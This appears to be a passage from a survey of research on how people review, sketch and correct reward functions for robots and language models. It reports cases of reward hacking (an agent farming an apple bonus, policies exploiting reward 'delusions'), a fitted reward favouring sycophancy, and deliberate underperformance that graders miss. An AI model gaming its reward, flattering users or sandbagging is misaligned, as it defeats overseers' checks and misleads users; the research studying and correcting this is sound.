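where w is a candidate for the true weights, R_w(ξ) is the total reward that w gives to the path, and β reflects how careful the expert is. In other words, experts are likely to write weights that produce good paths on the layouts they have seen. The formula makes no assumption about layouts they have not seen.

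Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w. The tool then looks for a new layout where the expert's response would reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose two candidates are equally likely and differ only in how strongly they penalise driving close to other cars. On an empty road, both produce the same path, so the expert's response can't distinguish them. Where two cars leave a narrow gap, one candidate drives through and the other waits. If the response would leave the tool 90% sure of one candidate, its uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to

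−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits,

a gain of 0.53 bits. The tool would choose the layout with the gap.

Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution used this tool and two simpler methods. One chose layouts at random, and the other chose those where other cars and cones were closest to the car. With each method, the experts revised their weights over four rounds. The researchers then tested the resulting rewards on new layouts and counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards developed with the tool led to the fewest violations on average.

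The layouts the tool chose tended to be ones where the current weights failed, although it does not search for failures directly. The experts also rated the car's behaviour on each layout, and judged the tool's choices more revealing than the crowded ones. Crowded layouts often repeated difficulties the experts had already dealt with. In some of the tool's most highly rated examples, the car broke none of the seven rules but only narrowly avoided a crash. A person watching could object to a near miss that no automatic check had flagged.

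The experts saw behaviour under all three methods, so the study compared ways of choosing which behaviour to show them. It had no group that revised weights without seeing the car drive. It also measured how good the final rewards were, not how often experts found a particular fault or changed a correct weight.

### Robots that name what they are unsure of

Two robot studies from 2026 compared naming a component with other kinds of help. In the mug-carrying experiment by Merker and colleagues, the robot's initial demonstrations had left either the distance to people or the distance to the laptop poorly specified. The twelve participants gave three new demonstrations for each of these two tasks under each of three conditions, physically guiding the arm:

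- With no guidance, the robot only asked for a demonstration.
- With a rollout, the robot first carried the mug once, using the reward it had learned.
- With an explanation, the robot named the component it was uncertain about.

To measure the effect, the researchers added each person's demonstrations to the initial ones and fitted new weights. They then calculated the true reward of the trajectories that these weights rated highest. They scaled the scores to the range of true rewards among the test trajectories, so a change of 0.01 is 1% of that range.

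| Condition | Average change in true reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| One rollout | −0.016 |
| Named component | +0.021 |

The advantage of naming the component was small but statistically significant, and most of it came from how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations. When the robot had named the laptop, the algorithm treated the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, which was about as bad as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

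The explanation did change what people attended to. Participants who heard the name of a component mostly reported concentrating on it, while those who watched a rollout often concentrated on the wrong one. This is the closest the study comes to testing error detection. Participants knew all four aims and that the robot was bad at the task, but often couldn't tell from one trajectory which component was at fault. Those who heard its name were told the answer, much as participants in the apartment experiment were by the red message about bedrooms and bathrooms.

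A feature's name can also be unclear. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept the arm as far away as they could. As a result, the distance to the laptop varied more between participants than it did when the robot gave no explanation. Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the name with a picture of the intended behaviour.

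Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. Workload was similar across all three conditions. One participant who preferred the rollout said that "seeing the path the robot thought was best" made flaws easier to identify.

The second study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, showed behaviour to all twelve participants. They watched pairs of simulated trajectories side by side and chose the better one, answering ten questions in each of two tasks. In half the conditions, the program also named the component it was uncertain about and asked participants to focus on it.

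In some conditions, the researchers separately had the algorithm discard what the initial demonstrations had implied about the poorly taught component, so that it would ask more about that component. Naming the component and discarding this information each significantly improved the true reward of the trajectories that the learned weights rated highest, and doing both worked best. Naming the component also made the questions easier to answer and lowered average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

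This result suggests that people can combine a component's name with the behaviour they see. But when a component is named, the method again interprets the answers differently, assuming that people judged only that component, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better answers.

Focusing on one component can also make it harder to judge how to balance it against the others. In simulations where the demonstrations had left one component poorly specified, naming it improved the learned reward at first, but further questions then made the reward worse. Each answer gave information about the named component but not about how to weigh it against the others. One participant also said it was unclear how much to prioritise the named component over the rest.

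In both studies, the researchers made sure that the robot named the right component. A reviewer checking a finished reward model has no such guarantee, and a wrong name could draw attention away from the fault. The method in these papers treats components as uncertain when they vary a lot between demonstrations, so it would not flag a wrong weight learned from demonstrations that all made the same mistake.

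Watching behaviour can reveal some faults that reading a component's name would not. In a kitchen demonstration for the second study, a robot arm carried a knife past a stove. The stove component measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score as well clear. The component's name and weight would look fine, but a person watching the arm could see how close it came to the stove.

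### What it costs to show behaviour

A reviewer can read a weight in seconds, but showing its effect requires a computer to find the behaviour that the reward favours. He and Dragan's tool considers 64 layouts and 500 candidate sets of weights before each proposal, which makes 32,000 planning problems. It solves them in large batches in about four minutes. Planning one path at a time, at the speed they report, would take about three and a half hours. Batching was possible because the simulated car follows simple equations. He and Dragan write that repeating full reinforcement learning inside the calculation would be impractical.

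The same constraint applied to the Lunar Lander study. Muslimani and colleagues ruled out most existing tools for designing rewards because they require training an agent, which would have taken too long for an interactive session. Participants made an average of 44 to 50 adjustments each, so showing them a newly trained lander after every adjustment would have required dozens of training runs per person.

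A trained policy is also imperfect evidence about a reward. It may behave badly because training failed, even if the reward is sound, or behave well because training has not yet gone far enough to exploit a flaw in the reward. In the medical-question experiment described earlier, a reviewer who sampled answers at step 200 would have seen a model that was still improving, because the decline came later.

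Even when a policy is perfectly trained, reviewers see only what it does in the situations they are shown. If a fault affects 1% of situations, a reviewer who watches 20 chosen at random has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing it. The reviewer would need to watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. He and Dragan's simple road had about 274,000 possible layouts for development. A tool that chooses informative layouts reduces the number a person must watch, but it can choose only from those its designers have included. He and Dragan warn that a car could still fail in unexpected ways if real conditions differ greatly from those used in development.

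Reviewing a reward's components also has an advantage, because a weight applies in every situation, including ones that nobody has simulated. A reviewer can notice a positive weight on hitting pedestrians without seeing a video that includes a pedestrian.

Showing bad behaviour on a physical robot can be dangerous, so *Asking Smarter Questions* used simulated trajectories. A safety filter would have made a real arm safe to watch, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour. The paper cites evidence that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

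## What reward-sketching tools let people see and correct

A person who sees a robot misbehave still has to express their objection as a change in the reward. Reward sketching lets them do this by playing a recording of an episode and drawing a curve beneath it, high where the robot is doing well and low where it is doing badly. Developers then train a reward model on many such curves.

People who use these tools read and edit reward values over time, and never see the model's weights. The model that learns from their curves is usually a neural network that takes in camera images. Sketching therefore can't show whether people can check a list of weights. It does avoid the hardest step in reading weights, which is predicting what behaviour they will cause. The person only has to notice when a moment in a recording deserves a higher or lower score.

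### From a drawn curve to a reward model

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, used the method to train a robot arm at DeepMind. Their procedure has five steps:

1. An operator steers the arm through some attempts at a new task.
2. An annotator moves a cursor along each recording, sees the matching video frame, and draws the arm's progress as a curve between 0 and 1. A green band at the top is for frames in which the arm has achieved the goal.
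3. The researchers train a neural network to predict reward from the camera images and the arm's own sensors.
4. The network assigns a reward to every frame in a large store of recordings, including those from other tasks.
5. The researchers train a policy on this store and run it on the real arm. Annotators can then sketch some of the new episodes.

One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. For the three main tasks, annotators sketched rewards for 894 episodes of lifting a green object, 1,201 of stacking a green object on a red one, and 585 of lifting a cloth. Each episode lasted up to 20 seconds. The stacking sketches covered about 3% of the 37,900 recordings in that dataset, and the network supplied the rewards for the rest.

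### Agreement on order but not on scale

Cabi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that annotators agreed closely on which moments of an episode were better than others but often drew their curves on different scales. They therefore trained the network mainly on how the moments ranked.

Take two frames from the same episode, t and q, where s is the height of the sketch and r is the network's prediction. If the annotator drew q more than 0.2 above t, the ranking loss is

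L_rank = max{0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1},

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose one annotator gives 0.3 to grasping the green block and 0.7 to holding it over the red one, while another gives 0.5 and 0.8. Both gaps exceed 0.2, so both sketches teach the same lesson. If the network predicts 0.50 and 0.55, the loss is 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.05 in either case, and training pushes the predictions apart until the gap reaches 0.1.

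A second loss fixes the level that counts as success:

L_success = max{0, 0.9 − r} if s > 0.85

L_success = max{0, r − 0.7} if s < 0.85.

The total is L_rank + 10 × L_success.

These formulas limit what a correction can achieve. Suppose the network predicts 0.95 throughout an episode in which the arm does nothing useful, and an annotator draws a flat line at 0.1. The ranking loss is zero because it only compares points that differ by more than 0.2, and the success loss reaches zero once the prediction falls to 0.7. The network can therefore learn from this sketch that the arm has not finished, but it needs other episodes to learn that the arm has barely started.

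### Repairing rewards after a policy exploits them

In early rounds, policies often exploited "delusions", Cabi and colleagues' term for high predicted rewards for unwanted behaviour. An annotator sketched rewards for some of the episodes in which a delusion appeared, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy. They typically repeated this two or three times per task. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded.

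The final policies lifted ordinary green blocks in 80% of trials and stacked them in 60%, so the full cycle can repair a reward well enough for a real robot to learn from it. It is harder to tell how much of the repair came from people spotting faults, because each round also added new robot data. The paper doesn't report how many delusions the annotators found or missed. The annotators also had an advantage over someone reviewing weights, because they could see a fault in the behavior of a policy that had learned to exploit it.

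The researchers expect sketching to work poorly for tasks where speed matters or movements repeat, as in walking, because people can't easily say which of two moments shows more progress.

### Clips chosen for their predicted reward

Waiting for a policy to exploit a fault can be dangerous. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead had people judge imagined behaviour. Their agent collects apples in a simulated 3D arena. In one version it can fall off the edge, and in another it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them sets its reward.

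Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas, and the researchers trained a network to generate the video that any series of actions would produce. A contractor then sketched 500 short clips of random actions, which the researchers used to train a first reward model. Next, they searched for the actions with the highest total predicted reward,

a* = argmax Σ r̂(x̂ₜ),

where x̂ₜ is the generated frame at step t and r̂ is the reward model's prediction for it. They made 100 clips this way and another 100 with the lowest predicted reward. If the model overrates some bad behaviour, the high-reward clips are likely to contain it, so a person can mark it down before any agent acts on it.

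The instructions fixed the scale. Contractors drew 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one and 10 for one very close. They drew −10 as soon as the agent came too near the edge or a block. They could redraw a curve until it looked right, but they found it hard to judge distances consistently, partly because the generated video was blurry.

In the arena with an edge, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, which led to more than 900 even in the best case. All the falls under the new method happened when contractors slipped while exploring. The finished agent made very few errors and ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. The new agent touched the red blocks more often than it fell off the edge, because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

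The low number of falls shows that people's curves can teach an agent to avoid a danger. But the instructions told contractors what the danger was and what number to give it, so they didn't have to find a fault themselves. Rahtz and colleagues also didn't compare the 200 selected clips with 200 additional random ones, and the agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches. Neither their study nor the DeepMind robot study included planted errors, so neither gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

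### Finding faults in the sketches and in the model

Rahtz and colleagues looked for bad sketches by training a small reward model on all of them and sorting them by how badly the model fitted each one. The worst-fitting sketches tended to have serious problems. The researchers corrected these, retrained the model and sorted again until they found no more. This catches careless drawing, but the model would learn to fit a mistake that a contractor makes every time, so those sketches would stay near the bottom of the list.

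To check the reward model itself, the researchers steered through the generated arena with a keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward. They could walk up to an apple and see whether the predicted reward rose, or start from the point where an agent had failed. In one case, an agent turned away from a visible apple, and the researchers could tell from the alternatives it had rejected that the reward model hadn't responded to the apple. Steering by hand gave them their clearest evidence about a reward model, but it was too slow for comparing many models.

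One of the worst faults was in a rule that the researchers had written. An agent that follows the sketches would walk up to an apple and stand there, so they added a bonus of 100 for eating it. The bonus applied whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an eaten apple vanishes. But the instructions told contractors to draw 0 whenever no apple was in view. An agent could therefore approach an apple, turn sharply away, collect the bonus and repeat. The sketched reward never exceeds 1 per step, so each bonus was worth as much as 100 steps beside an apple. The rule and the instructions were each short, readable and sensible, but combining them created the fault.

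### How closely people's curves follow events

In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured the agreement that the DeepMind researchers had described without numbers. They showed people five recordings of a robot making tea, four of which contained a deliberate mistake. One group of 18 reported the robot's progress from 0 to 100 at each stage, as annotators do when sketching rewards. Another 18 rated its performance on the same scale.

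| What the robot did | Average final progress | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer and carried on | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The question people answered determined which mistakes affected the score. Progress scores barely changed when the robot dropped the cup but still finished, so a reward model trained on them might not discourage rough handling. Ratings fell sharply after the drop, but they ended high for the robot that had failed at the start, apparently because people were judging its latest movements.

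In the four recordings with mistakes, progress reports had a standard deviation of about 16 points between people, compared with 20 to 28 for ratings. If the reports were normally distributed, two people would differ by about 18 points on average. That is close to the 0.2 gap Cabi and colleagues required before trusting the order of two frames.

In another study, 40 passers-by steered a robot arm to put a topping on ice cream, then reported progress while watching a replay. The six failed attempts all ended with reported progress below 90, while the successful ones averaged 98.8. But the participants were judging their own attempts, so they already knew how each had ended.

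### Tools from 2025 and 2026

With several recent tools, people make simpler marks and the software calculates the reward curve from them. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that people score frames from 0 to 1 inconsistently, and instead have annotators label each stretch of video as progress, regress or no change. In a speed test with five annotators, people labelled 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they marked where each subtask began and ended.

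In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of annotating 100 robot recordings. Twelve annotators took part, and two other reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the rules without revision.

| What annotators marked | Accepted | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Ends of subtasks and stretches of poor execution | 90% | 1.5 |
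| Ends of subtasks only | 96% | 1.1 |

The method with the highest acceptance rate, in which annotators mark only the ends of subtasks, also leaves out the most. Suppose a robot has finished six of nine subtasks in building a model aeroplane and is 80% of the way through inserting a screw, so its progress is 6.8/9, or 76%. If it drops the screw, progress should fall to 6/9, or 67%. Annotators using this method can't record the drop, and reviewers would still accept their work. Acceptance shows that people followed the rules, but it is weak evidence of whether they would notice a wrong reward.

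Cao and colleagues also tested whether better annotations improve a reward model. They retrained RoboMeter, an existing neural reward model, once on its original kind of progress curve and once on their own. They counted how often each version's predictions dropped after a known failure and later recovered. Their curves raised the rate from 59.7% to 70.2% on the aeroplane and from 49.3% to 84.9% on a model car. The aeroplane gain is modest, because random predictions would pass about 60% of the time if the test used three scores after each failure.

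Other tools let annotators check their work. *Beyond Success* (2025) describes a viewer that plots rewards over time after annotation. The interface in *ACAP* (2026) shows a progress curve beside the video and lets annotators revise any earlier mark.

People can also agree on scale when they have rules and score a whole episode at once. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot recordings from 1 to 10. In doubtful cases, they considered task completion first, then smoothness, collisions and efficiency. The reliability of a single expert's scores was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

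People can agree with each other and still miss things. In *RoboGrade* (2026), two annotators compared 200 pairs of robot videos and agreed on which was better in 88% of them. A review of cases where their choices differed from an automatic score found that they sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events. Camera position can also limit what people see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) asked people to rate how fully a robot had completed its task, then compared their ratings with scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. When a robot arm had to touch a person with a tool, people gave it higher scores than the benchmark did, because the video often didn't show whether the tool made contact.

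People scored simulated humanoid robots lower than the benchmark did. The benchmark rewarded staying upright and moving forward, but the raters didn't consider the resulting movement walking or crawling. The researchers call these differences tentative. Still, by scoring video alone, the raters probably exposed a fault in a hand-written reward.

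## Errors that researchers found by inspecting learned components and weights

A few research teams have found faults in learned reward models by reading the models' components and weights. In each case, the researchers had built the model themselves, and they often had a good idea of what might be wrong with it.

### A reward for sycophancy

Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 rubric items. Each item has a definition, a scoring scale and a quotation from the constitution. Each had to describe a single behaviour, so that a higher score always means more of that behaviour. For example, an early item on political balance became two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments.

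Many items rarely varied in the experiments. The researchers kept those whose scores carried at least about 0.47 bits of information in one of their four test settings, plus the items they planned to adjust. A yes-or-no behaviour that occurs in 10% of responses carries exactly this much:

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits.

This left 89 items. The researchers then fitted weights separately for three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded a set of responses on the 89 items. With the full constitution in its instructions, it also picked the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on until it had ranked them all. The fitting method assumes that the probability of picking response i at each step is

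P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ),

where r is the weighted sum of a response's grades and j runs over the responses still available. With two responses left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The positive weight suggests that Gemma ranked agreeable responses too highly despite its instructions.

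The researchers had reason to check the sycophancy weight, because earlier studies had found that preference data can reward sycophancy and it was one of the behaviours they had set out to test. It is also the only wrong weight they discuss. The example is good evidence that a reader who suspects a particular fault can confirm it from the weights, but not that someone reading all 89 weights without a suspicion would find it.

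### What the correction changed

To correct the incentive, Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the fitted reward r₀:

r = r₀ − β · σ · (sycophancy + performative independence).

Performative independence is the opposite of sycophancy: a model shifts its judgement away from what the user hopes to hear. σ is the standard deviation of the original reward, so with β = 1 the penalty for each extra grade of sycophancy is one standard deviation. If the fitted weight on sycophancy were +0.3 and σ were 1, a β of 0.5 would make the net weight −0.2.

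For each poem or mathematical solution in the training set, the researchers had five pieces of feedback, one written to justify each rating from 1 to 5. They used the new reward to choose among the five and fine-tuned the language model on the chosen feedback. The trained model then rated new texts twice, once after the user claimed to like the text and once after they claimed to dislike it. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for arguments, a type of text the researchers had kept out of training.

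Some of the gap remained, partly because of grading errors. If the grader gives a sycophantic response too low a sycophancy score, even a huge penalty will not stop the method from choosing it.

Changing a weight therefore changed the trained policy. But the penalty also worked on Qwen and GPT-OSS, whose fitted weights had not clearly rewarded sycophancy. So the improvement shows the effect of a strong penalty, but is only weak evidence of how much harm the wrong sign on Gemma's weight would have done.

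Other weights also had the effects their names suggest. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved the models' answers to the right, including on seven groups of political issues absent from training. Raising four helpfulness weights made the models more helpful and more harmful on requests where the more helpful answer tends to be less safe.

Increasing the reward for helpfulness also had the side effect of moving some models' political answers to the left, especially Gemma's under a strong conservative weighting. Someone reading the weights could have predicted the direction of the main effects, but probably not this side effect.

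### Checks that need no reader

A computer can rule out wrong signs without anyone reading the weights. Gaebler and colleagues refitted the weights so that rubric items describing desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and items describing undesirable ones could not have positive weights. They left only the two political items unconstrained. The data still determine how much each item counts.

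If the items were uncorrelated, a fitted weight of +0.3 on sycophancy would become 0 under this rule. The reward would then neither encourage nor discourage sycophancy, so developers would still have to choose a penalty. When items are correlated, the other weights change too, and some of the reward for sycophancy could shift to a permitted item that often accompanies it, such as warmth. The rule also forbids negative weights that only correct for correlation between items, like the one on the total number of rooms in the apartment model.

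On the test of helpfulness and harm, the constrained rewards for Gemma and Qwen had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 with five neural reward models, nearly as high as without the constraint. When the researchers repeated their main experiments with constrained weights, the results were also similar. The check relies on correct labels for each item's direction, and it cannot detect a weight of the wrong size or a missing item.

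Limiting what a reward model can express is another safeguard that does not depend on anyone noticing a fault. To test it, the researchers had language models read a description of a person, with a name and pronouns that indicated gender, and recommend one of two jobs. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The researchers then corrupted the preference data by flipping, with probability q, each preference that went against the stereotype, so at q = 1 every preference matched it.

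One rubric item measures how much a response changes when the person's demographic details are removed, but not which gender benefits, so no weight on it can favour stereotypes over their opposite. Policies trained with neural reward models became much more stereotyped as q rose, and the bias carried over to film recommendations, which were not in the training. Policies trained with the rubric changed little, with or without sign constraints.

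The researchers fit each rubric model to 800 rankings, only a quarter of which concerned job recommendations, but fine-tuned the neural models on 400 pairs that all concerned jobs. This imbalance may explain part of the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that a weight on confidence could let the bias back in if stereotyped recommendations happened to sound more confident.

### Behaviours that the rubric leaves out

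Limiting the components also leaves out behaviours that developers might want to control. Gaebler and colleagues warn that developers cannot directly control any behaviour missing from the rubric, and that training may push a policy towards it. For example, they left out deliberate underperformance because a grader cannot recognise it from one response without knowing what the model can do.

Cutting the 329 items to 89 also removed behaviours that were rare in the experiments. A yes-or-no behaviour that occurs in 5% of responses carries only 0.29 bits, so it would have fallen below the threshold and been removed unless the researchers needed it for steering. A rare but serious fault could therefore have no weight for a reviewer to inspect.

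The researchers also used a mild form of training, fine-tuning on the best response from a fixed pool. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, lets a policy generate new responses and find ones that exploit the grader, as happened with the rubric for medical questions. The researchers say their experiments don't show whether stronger training would lead to reward hacking.

### What decision trees revealed

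A decision tree is another readable form of reward, in which the score depends on a short series of branching decisions about the current state. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, fitted such trees to comparisons between trajectories. At each branching point, or node, the probability of going left is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w·x + b))),

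where x describes the state, w and b are learned, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Each path ends at a leaf with its own reward. The tree can output the reward of the likeliest leaf or an average over all of them. If a state has a 90% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 10% chance of reaching one worth 0, these outputs are 1 and 0.9. The likeliest leaf is easier to trace, because its reward comes from a single path.

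In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while staying within 2.4 units of the centre of a track. The researchers trained a tree with three nodes on random behaviour, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart left the track. They drew a heat map of how each node sorted every combination of cart position and pole angle. The tree had learned to reward a nearly upright pole, but no node clearly separated acceptable cart positions from unacceptable ones.

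Normal tests would have missed this omission, as the average scores out of 200 show.

| Reward used in training | Normal start | Start at the edge of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, likeliest leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

Kalra and Brown could see the fault before training a policy, while the same fault in the neural network's reward became apparent only after training. However, they already knew that their data contained little information about cart position, so they had reason to look for this fault.

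The researchers do not appear to have expected the faults they found in two Atari games, so these faults are better evidence that inspection can uncover unknown errors. They could not draw a simple heat map because the input was a stack of video frames. Instead, for each node, they sorted game states by how likely the node was to send each state left, and looked at the states at both ends.

In Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks and did not appear to detect hits. This is arguably a mild error, since a player who clears bricks sooner still collects more reward. In Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships, one node gave a reward of 1 when a shot seemed about to hit a ship, but 0 when it had just hit. The researchers looked further and noticed that the screen flashes yellow both when a ship explodes and when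 the player loses a life. The tree apparently gave a low reward for every flash.

Policies trained on the Beam Rider trees often moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Policies trained on a neural reward model did the same, so the trees' advantage was that the researchers could see a problem before training. Kalra and Brown left repairing the trees and retraining to future work.

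The trees also became hard to read as they grew. In a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, three nodes were enough, and the heat maps showed which pen strokes separated one digit from another. With digits from 0 to 9, the tree had fifteen nodes, and the researchers found it hard to tell how it sorted the digits, even though a policy trained on its averaged output earned 97.3% of the best possible return. In the Atari games, averaging over the leaves gave the best average scores, but this is the less readable output.

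### Where components get their names

Nodes in a decision tree have no names, so reviewers have to work out what each one responds to. In other structured reward models, each component has a name, and reviewers may assume it is accurate without checking.

Gaebler and colleagues found that the name of the sycophancy item in their own rubric was misleading. The first version graded features such as praising language, but praise can be deserved. In the rewritten version, the grader obtains a fresh response to the same request without the user's opinion, then measures how far the original judgement differs from it. Both versions would have appeared as "sycophancy" in a list of weights. The later experiment supports the new version, because penalising the item reduced a separate measure of sycophancy in the trained model.

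Laguna and colleagues named the ten concepts in their concept bottleneck model before training it. They trained the model to match GPT-4o's ratings on those concepts and tested it against more of GPT-4o's ratings, so a high test score means that the model's "honesty" matches what GPT-4o labels as honesty, which may differ from what people mean by it. The researchers also used a weighted sum of the same ten ratings to decide which response counted as preferred, so the ten concepts were bound to be enough to explain the preferences. They might not be enough to explain people's own choices.

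In the sparse autoencoder reward model by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o labels the features after the model has learned them. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The researchers print a few of the labels beside passages that activate each feature, and some labels fit poorly. A feature called "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of its three passages is a stock closing line inviting further questions. If polite closings activate the feature, the model rewards them too. The passages for "Derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases.

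The same paper's experiment with the weight of a safety feature, described earlier, does not test these labels. Zhang and colleagues chose the feature by calculating how strongly each feature's activity was associated with safe responses, without using GPT-4o's labels. The result confirms that the calculation found a feature connected with safety, but a reviewer reading the list would have only the labels. The researchers measured reward scores but did not train a policy with the changed weight.

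Researchers can also name a component after the test on which it does best. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) extracts many reward components from preference data and reports which of the top 100 scores highest on each quality in a benchmark. The highest of so many scores can be inflated by chance. If 100 components each scored 100 pairs of responses at random, the best would be expected to get about 62 or 63 right. Even a component that does predict humour well might also respond to length or tone.

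### Accurate concepts that carry something else

A concept's score can be highly accurate and still carry information that is not part of the named concept. A concept bottleneck leaks when that extra information helps with the final prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" more successfully by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Scores of 0.81 and 0.83 would both count as young, so the model could label "young" perfectly while using the difference between the scores to encode the team.

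*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that, because of leakage, a score of 0.83 for "young" does not mean an 83% chance that the person is young. Restricting scores to 0 and 1 reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm the model's performance. Researchers can look for it by using only concepts that should be irrelevant to the prediction. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the correct labels do, the scores must contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another check, in which researchers shuffle the concepts and retrain. On a task with ten image classes, accuracy should then drop to the chance level of 10%, and anything higher indicates leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

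Leakage matters most when somebody changes a component. If a safety score also reflects length, raising the weight on safety will encourage longer answers. Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed two measures of leakage, one for information about the final answer and one for information about other concepts. They found that these measures strongly predict how a model behaves when people intervene on its concepts. Laguna and colleagues mention leakage as a risk for concept bottlenecks but report only accuracy, so it is unclear how much leakage affects their reward model.

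### The nineteen heads of ArmoRM

ArmoRM, the model by Wang and colleagues, has nineteen named outputs, or heads, and weights that vary with the prompt. The heads are named after columns in eight datasets. For example, 200 people in the United States rated the responses used to train five of the heads, including helpfulness and correctness. GPT-4 rated the responses used to train another five, including honesty and a second version of helpfulness. Most responses had ratings from only one dataset, so heads from different datasets were trained on largely different samples of text.

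The weights are also harder to read than they look. They are never negative and always add up to 1, but the model subtracts a share of the verbosity score from each head before applying them. Suppose that for some prompt the weights are 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on correctness, and the model subtracts 0.5 of the verbosity score from helpfulness and 0.4 of it from correctness. The coefficient on verbosity is then

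−(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4) = −0.46.

A reader of the two weights would see no penalty. Wang and colleagues chose the shares to remove the correlation with verbosity in one dataset, so some correlation could remain in other text.

They tested the final score on a standard benchmark, where it performed well, but did not test the heads separately. Laguna and colleagues criticise this omission. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have checked all nineteen heads against independent ratings of the qualities in their names, though a few papers provide partial evidence.

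Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, scored 400 language model responses with ArmoRM's heads. Scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.98. The two heads were almost interchangeable on these responses, so a reviewer would learn little from seeing a weight of 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.1 on correctness instead of the reverse. This does not prove that either head is wrong, because the human raters hardly distinguished the two qualities either. Their helpfulness and correctness ratings favoured different responses in only 2.7% of pairs.

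Their results for heads trained on GPT-4's ratings are more worrying. They trained language models to be more helpful and more truthful, and the truthfulness scores fell. Many of the new responses were long and repetitive. When they had the same models answer again with controls on repetition, the responses were about half as long and the scores for both qualities rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Repetition had apparently lowered the truthfulness score, although the new answers may also have been more truthful. Scores from the heads trained on human ratings barely changed under the same controls.

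ArmoRM has no single internal direction of increasing reward, because its weights change with the prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, therefore averaged the directions of its nineteen heads and compared the result with directions representing six concepts, such as helpfulness and verbosity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the closest match was 0.08, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary neural reward model. However, the average could hide a head that matches its name well. Nadaf also reports that ArmoRM rewarded a confident tone and heavy formatting, but tested only two pairs of responses for each.

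*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that could test a head more directly. A language model rewrites a response to change one quality, such as its sentiment. Comparing the scores of the original and the rewrite would also include the effects of other changes made in rewriting, such as corrected typing errors. The researchers therefore have the model rewrite the response a second time to reverse the first change, and compare the scores of the two rewritten versions.

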